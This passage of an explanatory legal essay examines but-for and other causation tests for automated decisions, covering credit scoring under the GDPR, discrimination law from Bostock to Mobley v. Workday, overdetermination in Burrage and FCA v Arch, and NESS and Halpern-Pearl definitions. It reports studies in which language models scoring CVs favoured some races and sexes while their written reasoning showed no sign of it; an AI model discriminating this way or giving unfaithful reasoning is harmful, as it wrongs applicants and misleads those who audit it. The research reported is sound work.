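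Arthur Cox's *Brillen Rottler a review of the DSAR mechanism*, a law firm's note on the case, explains what the ruling means for compensation under Article 82. Claimants can't recover merely by alleging fear over a loss of control of their data. The damage doesn't have to come from processing, so failing to answer an access request can also lead to liability. The claimant's own conduct can break the causal link if it was the "determining" cause of the damage. This rule resembles proximate cause more than the but-for test, because a claimant who provokes an infringement in order to complain about it may lose even though the damage would not have occurred without the infringement.

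### A debt that belongs to someone else

Suppose the hypothetical customer with 40 points now sues. In the first scenario, the unpaid debt belongs to another person with the same name. Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and controllers to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. She argues that the agency failed to take those steps.

If the agency had acted lawfully, the debt would not have been in her file. Using the same formula, the agency would have given her a score of 70, and she would have got the contract. The explanation "without the debt you would have scored 70" is an input counterfactual, but correcting this input is also what the agency should have done, so here the explanation comes close to proving factual cause.

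The explanation falls short of full proof partly because a mix-up may affect more than one entry. Suppose the contract paid on time for five years also belonged to the namesake. Deleting the debt alone still gives 70, so the explanation remains true. But a careful agency would have separated the two files, leaving the customer with 60 points minus 5 for her change of address. At 55 she would have been below the operator's threshold anyway, so her claim for the lost contract would fail. To test her claim, the agency has to rerun the score with every correction it should have made. Deleting one item at a time, as in the Bayreuth order, wouldn't do this unless someone combined the right items.

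If the customer reported the mistake on a Monday and the operator refused her on the Tuesday, the agency might have acted lawfully without removing the debt in time. If nobody had reported it, she would have to show that reasonable checks would have found it. In both cases, the input counterfactual compares her real file with a perfect one, but the legal test compares it with the file a lawful agency would have had on the day of the refusal.

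Wrong entries do reach the courts, as in the German Federal Court of Justice's *Datenschutzgrundverordnung* (2025), which arose from an unlawful negative report to SCHUFA. A lower court had dismissed the claimant's damages claim, and the Federal Court of Justice sent that part of the case back for a new hearing. The issue was what a person has to put forward to establish non-material damage. An explanation of the score can't help much with that, because it doesn't show how the refusal affected her.

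### A correct file and an unlawful process

Now suppose that every entry is correct, including the debt. The infringement is that no exception under Article 22(2) applied, or that the agency did not offer the human review that Article 22(3) required. The customer receives the same explanation, and it is still true that she would have scored 70 without the debt. But the agency did nothing wrong by recording the debt, so the score of 70 is no evidence of what would have happened without the infringement.

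No other change to her data would help either, because it could change her score but not the infringement. If she had scored 90 and got her contract, the agency would have been acting just as unlawfully.

She needs to know what the operator would have done if the agency had obeyed the law. The agency might have obtained her explicit consent and produced the same 40 points. Or it might have supplied no score, and the operator could then have asked her for a deposit, assessed her circumstances manually, or turned her away for lack of information. If a person had reviewed her case, she might have explained that she had fallen behind on payments during an illness and had since agreed a repayment plan.

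Evidence about the missing review would have to come from people's behaviour. If the company has reviewers for other customers and they approve three in ten of those who score about 40, this customer would probably lose in a court that asks whether approval was more likely than not. If they approve seven in ten, she would have a reasonable case, particularly if her reasons resembled those of the customers they approved. National courts in the EU apply their own standards of proof, but under any of them this evidence can't come from the model.

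The woman in Bayreuth was in much the same position. LG Bayreuth found that the agency met none of the exceptions in Article 22(2). It had no contract with her, nobody had argued that she had consented, and the court held that the German provision on scoring could not authorise the practice. A replacement provision had failed to pass before the end of the parliamentary term. The agency also had no procedure for human intervention and had not properly explained its scores.

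Even so, she received nothing for the loans themselves. The court thought it quite conceivable that the banks would have turned her down even if the agency had followed all the rules. This is a brief conduct counterfactual, which the judges reached without changing any item in her file. They awarded her €3,000 for non-material damage, though she had asked for at least €5,000. She had told them that she felt like an outcast, unable to get a loan, overdraw her account or buy in instalments. The judges accepted that she felt powerless because she was subject to an automated process without knowing which data counted for or against her. In setting the sum, they weighed the number of infringements against the likelihood that lawful conduct would have brought her no better result.

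For that kind of harm, the missing explanation was part of the cause. A missing explanation is harder to connect with a refusal. CK asked D & B about her score after losing the phone contract, so D & B's failure to explain cannot have caused that loss, but such a failure could cause a later one. For example, a customer might ask in March and not be told about a false debt that a proper answer would have revealed. If she loses another contract in June because the debt is still there, she can argue that she would have had it removed by then. She would have to show what she would have done with the information, as the patient did in *Darnley*.

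### The other company's decision

All these examples assume that the operator followed the score. The agency can calculate that a customer would have had 70 points, but only the operator knows whether 70 would have been enough. It may have applied a higher threshold to new customers, or refused her because she already owed it money.

The German courts disagree about who has to prove whether a score played a part in a refusal. In Bayreuth, the judges went through the list of enquiries with the woman and accepted her account that each one they included had ended in a refusal. Since the banks were paying for the scores, the court presumed that they relied on them, and left it to the agency to prove otherwise. OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), a higher regional court's notice that it intended to dismiss an appeal in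 another case, is much stricter. The claimant there only vaguely suspected that they had lost a tenancy because of a bad score. The judges did not find it sufficiently probable that the score had even contributed, and pointed out that a landlord may prefer someone who offers more rent. They would not shift the burden of proof to the agency, because it had no insight into the landlord's decision.

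Their caution is understandable for a private landlord, who may have many reasons to choose one tenant over another. It is less convincing for large companies that process small contracts automatically, where a low score often decides the outcome and the customer cannot see that it did.

In Austria the same problem can prevent a person from getting an explanation at all. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019. A lower court held that he was entitled to an explanation, because companies could use such scores to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling in June 2026 (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). The lower court had not established that anyone had taken a concrete decision about him based on the score, and the possibility was not enough. So a person who suspects a bad score has to show that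 it mattered before she can demand an explanation, even though the explanation might have helped her do so. Her best starting point may be the refusal letter, since some of the banks in the Bayreuth case had referred to the woman's poor score.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including most systems for assessing individuals' creditworthiness. The deployer, the body that uses the system, must explain to the people affected "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and the main elements of the decision, even if the decision is not fully automated. Once the Act's rules on high-risk systems apply, a bank that runs its own scoring model would have to explain how much the model's output mattered, which is the information missing in Bamberg. It is less clear whether a phone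 operator that only buys a finished score counts as a deployer. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR remains the main route for fully automated decisions.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, including Article 22, some of which Datenschutzbehörde's *Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025) summarises. The new Article 22 would state when fully automated decisions are allowed, replacing the present right not to be subject to them. It would also clarify that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it. A phone operator that scored its own applicants would then find it easier to show a lawful basis. If it succeeded, a refused customer could no longer complain that the decision was automated, and would have to rely on some other infringement, such as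 a false debt or a missing review. The Bayreuth court's objection that a separate agency like D & B has no contract with the customer would still apply.

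## Discrimination claims: changing one protected attribute

Discrimination law forbids an employer or lender to treat a person worse because of her sex, race or another protected attribute. Changing that attribute in the input and running the model again therefore tests something very close to what the court has to decide. A phone customer who complains of an unlawful process, by contrast, has to show what a lawful process would have produced, and changing an entry in her file seldom shows that.

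### "Because of" sex

In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the US Supreme Court decided three cases in which employers had fired someone for being gay or transgender. After ten years working for a Georgia county, Gerald Bostock joined a gay softball league and soon lost his job. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to dismiss or refuse to hire anyone "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The list does not include sexual orientation, but the court held by six votes to three that firing someone for being gay is firing them because of sex.

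Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, took "because of" to mean but-for causation, which a court tests by seeing whether the outcome changes when it changes "one thing at a time". He imagined a man and a woman who are both attracted to men and whose employer sees them as alike in every other way. If the employer fires only the man, he would have kept his job had he been a woman.

A but-for cause need not be the only one. If one driver runs a red light and another fails to signal a turn, both failures can be but-for causes of the collision. An employer therefore can't escape liability by naming a second factor that contributed. In a 1971 case, a company refused to hire women with young children but hired men with young children. The company lost even though motherhood mattered as well as sex.

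Statistical accuracy is no defence either. In 1978 the court ruled against an employer that took larger pension contributions from women because women live longer on average. The prediction was accurate for women as a group, but any individual woman might die as early as a man. Learned models rely on this kind of group pattern.

The but-for test doesn't specify what to hold constant when the protected attribute changes. The court changed Bostock's sex and kept his attraction to men. If his being gay is held constant instead, the changed employee is a lesbian, whom the county would presumably have fired too. The court answered that Title VII protects individuals, so an employer that mistreats both gay men and lesbians doubles its liability. This reasoning is harder to apply to bisexual employees, because changing the sex of a man attracted to both men and women produces a woman attracted to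 both, and an employer that fires bisexual people would fire either of them.

### Which claims use the test

Bostock brought a disparate treatment claim, alleging that his employer intentionally treated him worse because of a protected attribute. Since 1991, a claimant under Title VII can also win by showing that the attribute was a "motivating factor", even if it was not a but-for cause. But an employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway owes no damages, so compensation still depends on but-for causation.

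Other statutes are stricter. An 1866 law against race discrimination in contracts requires the claimant to prove but-for causation, and that burden stays the same throughout the lawsuit, according to the National Law Review's *'But-For' Causation Under Bostock*. Claims of intentional age discrimination in employment also require but-for causation.

In a disparate impact claim, the claimant challenges a practice that looks neutral but excludes one group more than another. She doesn't have to prove intent, or that changing her own sex or race would have changed the decision. The causal question is whether the practice produced the difference between the groups, and the employer can defend the practice as necessary for the job. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the federal agencies responsible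 to stop using this theory. Private claimants still rely on it.

### A hiring model with and without sex

An invented model scores job applications, and a company interviews everyone with at least 70 points:

score = 50 + 4 × (years of experience) − 6 × (years of career gap) − 8 (if the applicant is a woman)

A woman with eight years' experience and a one-year gap scores 68, so the company rejects her. If only the sex field is changed, her score rises to 76 and she gets an interview, so her sex is a but-for cause of the rejection. The gap is also a but-for cause, because without it she would have scored 74 and been interviewed, but under Bostock this second cause doesn't excuse the company.

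A counterfactual explanation might mention neither. Another six months' experience would have brought her to exactly 70, and under some distance functions that would be the closest change. The law-school model's explanations could leave out race in the same way. To find out whether sex mattered, she has to ask for a counterfactual that changes her sex.

Even then she has proved only causation, and disparate treatment also requires intent. A company that knowingly uses sex as an input to its model would struggle to deny relying on it. Its denial would be more plausible if a supplier's model had learned to infer sex from first names and nobody had noticed.

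Now the company deletes the sex field and retrains the model. Career gaps carry some of the information that the deleted field supplied, so the new model gives them more weight:

score = 46 + 4 × (years of experience) − 10 × (years of career gap)

The same woman still scores 68. The model no longer has a sex field to change, and a man with the same record would also score 68. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, all with eight years' experience, and 40 of the women and 10 of the men have a one-year gap. The company interviews 60 women and 90 men. With the old model it would have interviewed 60 women and all 100 men, so deleting the sex field meant ten fewer men got interviews and no more women did.

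The rejected woman now has a disparate impact claim. Women's interview rate is two-thirds of men's, and under a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below four-fifths is evidence of adverse impact. The company would have to show why a career gap matters for the job.

The new model also complicates her claim about the old one. If the company had left sex out from the start, she would still have scored 68, so removing sex from the process does not reverse the old decision, even though changing her sex does. In Bostock's case the two comparisons give the same result, because without the alleged rule against gay employees he would have kept his job. They can differ for a learned model because removing one input changes the weights of the others. She can still satisfy the Supreme Court's version of the test, which changes the employee's sex. But the company could argue that she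 would not have got the interview even without its unlawful use of sex, and that she should therefore receive little or no compensation for losing it.

Deleting the sex field gives no protection if another field refers to sex. The court in Bostock imagined an employer that asks applicants to tick a box if they are gay and has someone redact every other clue to their sex. It considered this sex discrimination because an applicant's sex helps determine whether the box applies. A CV that lists the captaincy of a women's hockey team raises the same problem. If the applicant were a man, the entry would presumably name a men's team, so an investigator who changes the sex field has to change that line too. A career gap can stay unchanged, because a man can have an identical one and the model would penalise him equally.

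### Separating the paths

Some of the difference between the groups may be justified, and a single interview rate can't show how much. A structural causal model, a set of equations stating how each variable depends on the others, can help divide the difference into parts. In the hiring example, one equation gives the chance of a career gap for women and for men, and another is the scoring formula. Sex can affect the result directly, through the sex field, and indirectly, through career gaps.

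Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, set out the standard formulas. With P for the proportion interviewed, and men as the starting point, they become:

direct effect = P(women with the gaps they would have had as men) − P(men)

indirect effect = P(men with the gaps they would have had as women) − P(men)

| | Model with sex | Model without sex |
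|---|---|---|
| Men interviewed | 100% | 90% |
| Women interviewed | 60% | 60% |
| Total effect of being a woman | −40 points | −30 points |
| Direct effect | −10 points | 0 |
| Indirect effect, through career gaps | 0 | −30 points |

In the model that includes sex, the two effects add up to only 10 of the 40 points. The other 30 come from women who have a gap they would not have had as men, and whom the model rejects only because of the gap and their sex together.

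The direct effect is 40 points when calculated from the women, whose interview rate rises from 60 to 100 per cent if they keep their own career gaps and only the sex field changes. This matches the comparison in Bostock, since each of the 40 rejected women can say that changing her sex alone would have got her an interview. An expert who reported a direct effect of 10 points to a court would have applied the formula correctly but missed three-quarters of the possible claimants.

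It is harder to calculate a world counterfactual, such as whether a particular rejected woman would have got an interview under the model without sex if she had been born a man. The data don't determine how many of the 40 rejected women would have had no gap as men. The number is 30 if every man with a gap would also have had one as a woman, and 36 if having a gap as a man is unrelated to having one as a woman. It could also be all 40.

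Binkyte and colleagues illustrate which differences are acceptable with the example of an employer suspected of favouring applicants with certain political beliefs. They regard any effect along the direct path from politics to the hiring decision as discrimination. Politics may also influence where people live and how much community service they do. Home address is a proxy, because an employer can't normally justify choosing people by address. They call community service an explaining variable, because it may show that someone is suitable for the job. A path-specific effect measures what happens to the decision when the applicant's politics change along one chosen path and stay as they were along the rest.

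The equations don't determine whether a career gap is a relevant variable or a proxy. It might be relevant for a job that requires up-to-date knowledge of a fast-changing field, but only a proxy when the job is warehouse work. Binkyte and colleagues suggest that domain experts classify each variable. They also warn that small differences in the assumed causal structure can greatly change the results, and that it may be impossible to separate two paths if one intermediate variable affects the other, as social status affects education.

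### Cook County's evidence from neighbourhoods

Often the records contain no information about race. In *County of Cook v. HSBC North America Holdings, Inc. et al*, the Illinois county that includes Chicago sued HSBC under the Fair Housing Act, alleging that the bank had targeted minority homeowners for predatory subprime mortgages and that thousands of them lost their homes as a result. HSBC had reported the borrower's race or ethnicity for only 141 of the 19,384 Cook County mortgages it bought from other lenders between 2004 and 2007.

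The county used place of residence instead, comparing neighbourhoods where minority homeowners made up 30 per cent or less with neighbourhoods where they made up more. According to its complaint, HSBC was 2.3 times as likely to foreclose on a home where the share was 31 to 50 per cent, and 3.8 times as likely where it was 50 to 70 per cent. Such figures can support a claim that a lender's practices harmed one group more than another, but they can't show what would have happened to any one family if it had been white. The neighbourhoods may also have differed in income and house prices.

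Binkyte and colleagues describe this as a credit scoring case, and propose asking whether the bank would have approved the same applicants if it had ignored their addresses. That doesn't fit the complaint, in which the county objected to loans that HSBC had made, not to loans it had refused, so approval was part of the alleged harm. The algorithms mentioned in the complaint were used to choose who received marketing material. Applying the but-for test would require asking what mortgage a family would have had without that marketing, and whether it would have kept its home.

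In 2018 the judge allowed both the disparate treatment and the disparate impact claims to continue, because at that stage he had to assume that the allegations were true. But he ruled out compensation for most of the county's claimed losses on grounds of proximate cause. The county could seek the cost of serving eviction notices and handling foreclosures, which followed directly from the alleged discrimination. It could not seek compensation for lost property tax or urban blight, which had too many other possible causes, such as the 2008 recession. Another bank won a similar lawsuit by the county without a trial in February 2022, according to Orrick's *District Court grants summary judgment in discriminatory lending suit* (2022).

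### Mobley v. Workday in late 2026

Even less data is available in the best-known American lawsuit over AI in hiring. Derek Mobley says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday's platform and that every employer turned him down. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Judge Rita Lin found in 2024 that he had not alleged that Workday intended employers to use its tools in a discriminatory way, but his disparate impact claims continued.

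In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. Workday argues that federal age discrimination law doesn't give job applicants disparate impact claims, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

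Another claimant, who has asthma and has survived cancer, raised the issue of proxies. She alleges that the software can infer poor health from gaps in employment or a history of medical leave. Lin allowed this claim to go ahead in June 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin decided only that the claimant was entitled to add these allegations at that point. No one has yet proved that the software makes such inferences. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports Workday's reply that its technology looks at job qualifications and not at protected traits. The same could be said of the hiring model without a sex field, which still selected a third fewer women than men for interview.

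Workday has tested its products for bias, but the claimants can't see the data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman and colleagues) describes a May 2026 ruling that the data are privileged because Workday's lawyers curated them.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to reject the proposed nationwide classes and break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. To belong to the group, a person must show that one of Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" her, and Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority of members. The claimants' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday had to hand over don't include it. The expert also declined to give an opinion on causation.

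Workday also points out that the claimants report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison comes close to a conduct counterfactual, because it suggests what happens to applicants without the software. But it is weak evidence, since people who got the jobs they wanted had little reason to join the lawsuit. Comparing rejection rates by age at the same employer before and after it switched on a feature would be much more informative, but would require the missing ages. Lin is due to hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027.

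### Swapping the name on a CV

A researcher with access to a model can create the missing comparison by sending it the same application under different names. Economists and sociologists have long done this with real employers. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did it with commercial language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and with several open models.

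In earlier tests, telling the models not to discriminate had seemed enough to remove the bias. Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, and an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Interview rates for otherwise identical candidates then differed by up to 12 per cent, and the differences favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Title VII protects individuals of every race and both sexes, so a white man who lost an interview this way could also point to his race or sex as a but-for cause.

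Removing names would not have solved the problem, because the models could also infer race from the college a candidate had attended. The reasoning the models wrote before answering gave no sign of the bias, so a rejected candidate given that reasoning as an explanation would not have learned of it. Karvonen and Marks then altered the internal representations of race and sex in the open models, which they could edit directly. This reduced the differences to below 2.5 per cent in every test, and usually to below 1 per cent.

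Another experiment from the same year had a different result for Black men. An, Huang, Lin and Tai (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave Black men lower ones. At a given pass mark, the differences would change the chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. The size and even the direction of the bias depend on the model and the instructions, so a claimant needs a test of the system her employer used, set up as the employer had it.

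### The objection to switching race or sex

Some scholars doubt that "the same person, but of another race" describes anyone. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, takes her title from a comedy sketch in which Murphy disguises himself as a white man to find out how white people treat each other. The sketch treats race as something a person can change with make-up while everything else stays the same. Kohler-Hausmann argues that this reduces race to its outward signs. If race is a social category, made up partly of history and how people treat one another, it can't be separated from the rest of a person's life.

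Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply the argument to structural causal models. These models assume that one path can change while the others work as before. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. In the hiring example, the expectation that women will interrupt their careers to look after children would be part of what it means to be a woman in that society. On this view, "men with the gaps they would have had as women" is not a coherent group, and the indirect effect in the table measures nothing.

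One reply is that courts and audit studies need only a much narrower comparison. The two employees in Bostock are identical only "to the employer's mind", so nobody has to imagine a whole life lived as the other sex. Binkyte and colleagues describe a similar shift in research, from changing a person's sex to changing how the employer perceives it, for instance by sending two matching CVs with different names. This is a good reply for disparate treatment claims, because they concern how the employer responded to what it saw.

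Someone still has to decide which other details should change along with the protected attribute. A first name may suggest social class as well as race. If the applicant's sex is changed, the hockey team has to change too, but on the usual view the career gap does not. As Kohler-Hausmann would expect, these are decisions about what sex or race consists of, but a court can make them one at a time when the model has a known list of inputs.

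The narrower comparison doesn't solve the problem of calculating how many rejected women would have had no career gap as men. Disparate impact law doesn't need that number, because it starts with the interview rates of real women and real men. Identical records also don't always describe equally good candidates. Binkyte and colleagues point out that a woman who applies for a technical profession despite social expectations may be more motivated than the average man with the same goals, so a model that scores their records equally could undervalue her.

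## Decisions with more reasons than they needed: Burrage, FCA v Arch and a scoring model

An overdetermined outcome has more causes than it needed, and the but-for test seems to imply that nothing caused it. Two supreme courts have considered this problem in recent years, one in a criminal case and one in an insurance case, and reached opposite conclusions.

### A death after several drugs

The US Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014) concerned the death of Joshua Banka, a long-time drug user. On 14 April 2010 he smoked marijuana, injected oxycodone, and bought a gram of heroin from Marcus Burrage. He injected some of the heroin at once and more after midnight, and his wife found him dead the next morning. Federal law sets a minimum sentence of 20 years for supplying heroin if death "results from the use of such substance".

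A toxicologist found traces of heroin, oxycodone, codeine and two sedatives in Banka's body. Only morphine, which the body produces from heroin, was above the normal level for medical use. The toxicologist and a medical examiner agreed that the heroin had contributed to his death. Neither could say whether he would have lived without it, although the examiner thought his death would have been much less likely. The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough, and the jury convicted Burrage.

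All nine justices agreed to reverse that conviction. Justice Scalia wrote that "results from" ordinarily requires but-for causation. He gave the example of a baseball game in which the visiting team's first batter hits a home run. If the team wins 1–0, everyone would agree that the victory resulted from the home run. If it wins 5–2, people would be surprised to read in the newspaper that the victory resulted from that home run.

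The government pointed out that at least 46 per cent of overdose deaths in 2010 involved more than one drug. It wanted the law to cover any drug that contributed to a fatal combination. Scalia objected that the government couldn't specify how large the contribution had to be, and asked whether making death 50, 15 or 5 per cent more likely would do. He also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor agreed with the result because of lenity, but disagreed with the majority's reading of "because of" in discrimination law.

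Burrage was still guilty of distributing heroin, which carried up to 20 years in prison. Courts generally make an exception to the but-for test when two people independently give someone a fatal wound at the same moment. Both are held liable, even though the victim would have died if only one of them had acted. The court in Burrage didn't have to accept or reject that exception, because no expert had said that the heroin alone would have killed Banka.

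### One case of Covid within 25 miles

In *FCA v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd*, Lords Hamblen and Leggatt (2021) refused to treat the but-for test as a minimum requirement for causation. Many small businesses had insurance against interruption caused by a notifiable disease within 25 miles of their premises. In March 2020 the UK government imposed national restrictions in response to Covid-19. Under an agreement with eight insurers, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a regulator, brought a test case on behalf of policyholders. The case covered 21 sample policy wordings, according to the court's press summary, *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021).

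The insurers asked what would have happened if there had been no Covid within 25 miles of a particular business but every other case in the country had still occurred. The judges accepted that the government would probably have imposed the same restrictions. But the same is true of every other business, and about 20 such circles cover more or less the whole of England. If each circle were tested separately, the cases in it would not count as a cause of the restrictions, although all the cases together caused them.

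Hamblen and Leggatt agreed that the but-for test gives the right answer in the vast majority of cases. But it counts far too many things as causes, and it also misses some real ones. In an example they adapted from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, 20 people push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No one person's push is necessary or sufficient, yet it would be absurd to say that nobody caused the bus's destruction. The same is true when a company's directors vote unanimously to sell a dangerous product and a majority would have been enough.

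In FCA v Arch, the UK Supreme Court held that each case of Covid that had occurred by the date of a government measure was a separate and equally effective cause of that measure. A policyholder therefore only had to show that at least one of those cases was within the 25-mile radius set by the policy.

One insurer also argued that the court should weigh all the cases inside the circle against all those outside, which would have made the insured cases look trivial almost anywhere in the country. Hamblen and Leggatt asked what share would be enough, 40 per cent or 30, and found no answer in the policies. They avoided choosing a percentage by holding that a single case inside the circle was enough. Scalia had made nearly the same complaint about contributing causes, and had required but-for causation instead.

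Leggatt and Hamblen had both earlier accepted the kind of argument they rejected in *Arch*. A hotel in New Orleans had claimed for lost business after a hurricane damaged both the hotel and the city. Leggatt, as one of three arbitrators, and then Hamblen, as the judge on appeal, decided that the insurance didn't cover losses the hotel would have suffered anyway because of the damage to the city. The Supreme Court overruled that decision in *Arch*.

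### Why the answers differed

The difference in wording does not fully explain why the courts reached different conclusions. Scalia relied on the ordinary meaning of "results from", but Hamblen and Leggatt said that their conclusion would be the same for a policy that used "as a result of".

The judges were deciding which risks the insurers had agreed to cover, so fault was irrelevant. Anyone who sells insurance against infectious disease knows that an outbreak may spread beyond 25 miles and that the authorities will respond to the whole of it. A but-for test would have removed cover just when a disease was widespread enough to close businesses across the country. In effect, the policies would have excluded any loss that cases outside the 25-mile radius had also caused. The judges thought that insurers who wanted such an exclusion should have written one.

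The court in *Burrage* had to decide whether a man should go to prison for at least 20 years because of a death. The prosecution had to prove causation beyond reasonable doubt, and any doubt about what the statute meant counted in his favour. Congress could also have written "contributes to" if it had wanted a weaker test.

The evidence also differed. In *Arch* the judges knew roughly how the restrictions had come about, and that no single case of Covid had been necessary. In *Burrage* nobody knew whether the other drugs would have killed Banka without the heroin, so it may not have been a case of overdetermination. If an expert had testified that Banka would have lived without the heroin, the same test would have supported the conviction. Scalia cited two federal appeals in which the test had supported a conviction, although one of the victims had several drugs in her system.

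A refused borrower who sues for negligence can't simply rely on *Arch*. Hamblen and Leggatt said that whether one of very many events counts as a cause always depends on the context. For example, CMS's *Rehman & Others v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* describes a case from the same pandemic in which relatives of care home residents who had died sued the Health Secretary and the homes. The relatives argued that it was enough for the defendants to have materially contributed to the harm or materially increased the risk of it. Master Davison held that neither argument had a real prospect of success. According to CMS, such claims must normally meet the ordinary but-for test.

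### Five warning flags

A hypothetical lender refuses anyone with at least three of five warning flags: a missed payment, a recent change of address, a new job, heavy overdraft use, and several recent credit applications. An applicant has all five, two more than are needed for a refusal, just as the winning team in Scalia's 5–2 game scored two more runs than it needed.

Without the missed payment she would still have four flags and the lender would still refuse her. Removing any other single flag would give the same result, so no single flag is a but-for cause of the refusal. Removing two leaves three, which is also too many. The smallest change that gets her the loan removes three flags, and there are ten ways to choose three from five.

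A counterfactual explanation might be that she would have got the loan without the missed payment, the change of address and the new job. Nine others are equally true and equally short. Each flag appears in six of the ten, so an explanation chosen at random has a 40 per cent chance of leaving out any particular flag.

The number of explanations grows quickly. Suppose there are 20 flags and the threshold is 14, as in one version of the bus example. An applicant with all 20 has to lose seven to fall below the threshold, and there are 77,520 ways to choose those seven. Each is a separate explanation that leaves out the other 13 flags. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several explanations, but reading all of these at one a minute would take almost 54 days.

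To apply the but-for test, a court has to know where the flags came from. Suppose one of the applicant's five flags is false because a credit agency carelessly confused her with someone else. If the agency had been careful, she would have had four flags, and the lender would still have refused her. Her claim for the lost loan fails for the same reason as Mrs Barnett's claim against the hospital.

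If the same mix-up produced three false flags, a careful agency would have left her with only two flags, and she would have got the loan. The agency's carelessness is then a but-for cause of the refusal, although none of the three false flags is a but-for cause by itself. The court removes the wrongful conduct and everything that followed from it, however many inputs that affects.

The difficult case arises when three unconnected agencies each supplied one false flag. Each can truthfully say that there would still have been four flags without its mistake. If the court tests them one at a time, all three escape liability, although together their mistakes caused her to be refused the loan. A well-known American textbook, which Scalia quotes, proposed that if several people's combined conduct is a but-for cause, and testing them separately would absolve them all, each person's conduct counts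 as a cause. The textbook acknowledged in 1984 that no court had approved that wording. Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that English-speaking legal systems do impose liability when there are three or more factors and any two would have been enough, which is close to the position of the three agencies.

### The NESS test

Lawyers have another way to reach that result. Under the NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed, a condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions sufficient for the result. The missed payment and any two other flags are sufficient for a refusal, but those two flags alone are not, so the missed payment is a cause. The same reasoning applies to every other flag. On this test, each of the three careless agencies contributed to the refusal, and each person who pushed the bus contributed to its fall.

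The NESS test also counts a single false flag as a cause when the other four are correct, although the applicant would not have got the loan even if the agency had been careful. A court that used the test would still have to compare her position with the one she would have been in without the agency's carelessness, at the latest when it decided her compensation.

Wright accepts that very small contributions count as causes. On his view, a teaspoon of water poured into a flood is part of what caused the damage, even if the person who poured it should not be held liable. Hamblen and Leggatt quote this passage but disagree with it insofar as it treats causation as purely a question of fact.

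The computer scientist Joseph Halpern objects instead that the NESS test leaves "sufficient" undefined. This matters most in cases of pre-emption, where one cause produces the outcome and thereby prevents a backup from doing so.

### The trainee and the supervisor

In a standard example, a trainee assassin shoots and kills his victim, but his supervisor would have fired if the trainee had lost his nerve. The victim would have died anyway, so the trainee's shot is not a but-for cause of the death, although the shot obviously killed him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that courts impose liability for the cause that operated but not for the one it pre-empted, which agrees with common sense.

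The NESS test correctly counts the trainee's shot as a cause of the death, because the shot was sufficient. But the supervisor's readiness to fire also guaranteed that the victim would die, whatever the trainee did. If "sufficient" means only that the outcome was guaranteed, her readiness is a sufficient set with one member, and the test would count it as a cause too, even though she never fired.

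Sander Beckers, who works on formal theories of causation, has repaired the test by defining sufficiency within a structural causal model. Two equations are enough for this example:

supervisor shoots = supervisor is ready and trainee does not shoot

victim dies = trainee shoots or supervisor shoots

A set of conditions is directly sufficient for an outcome if it fixes the outcome's value in its own equation, whatever values the other variables take. The trainee's shot does this in the second equation. The supervisor's readiness does not appear in that equation, so it could contribute to the death only through a chain of direct causes that included a shot by the supervisor, who never fired. Under the repaired test, only the trainee's shot is a cause.

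### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Halpern and Judea Pearl approached the problem from the but-for side. They kept the idea of changing a suspected cause, but allowed some other facts to stay fixed while it changes. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, set out the modified version of their definition. A set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

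1. The facts and the outcome both really occurred.
2. There is a way to change those facts, while holding some set of other variables at their actual values, so that the outcome does not occur.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

A but-for cause is the special case of an actual cause in which nothing else has to be held fixed. In the assassins' case, the supervisor did not shoot. If we hold that fixed and remove the trainee's shot, the victim lives, so the trainee's shot is an actual cause.

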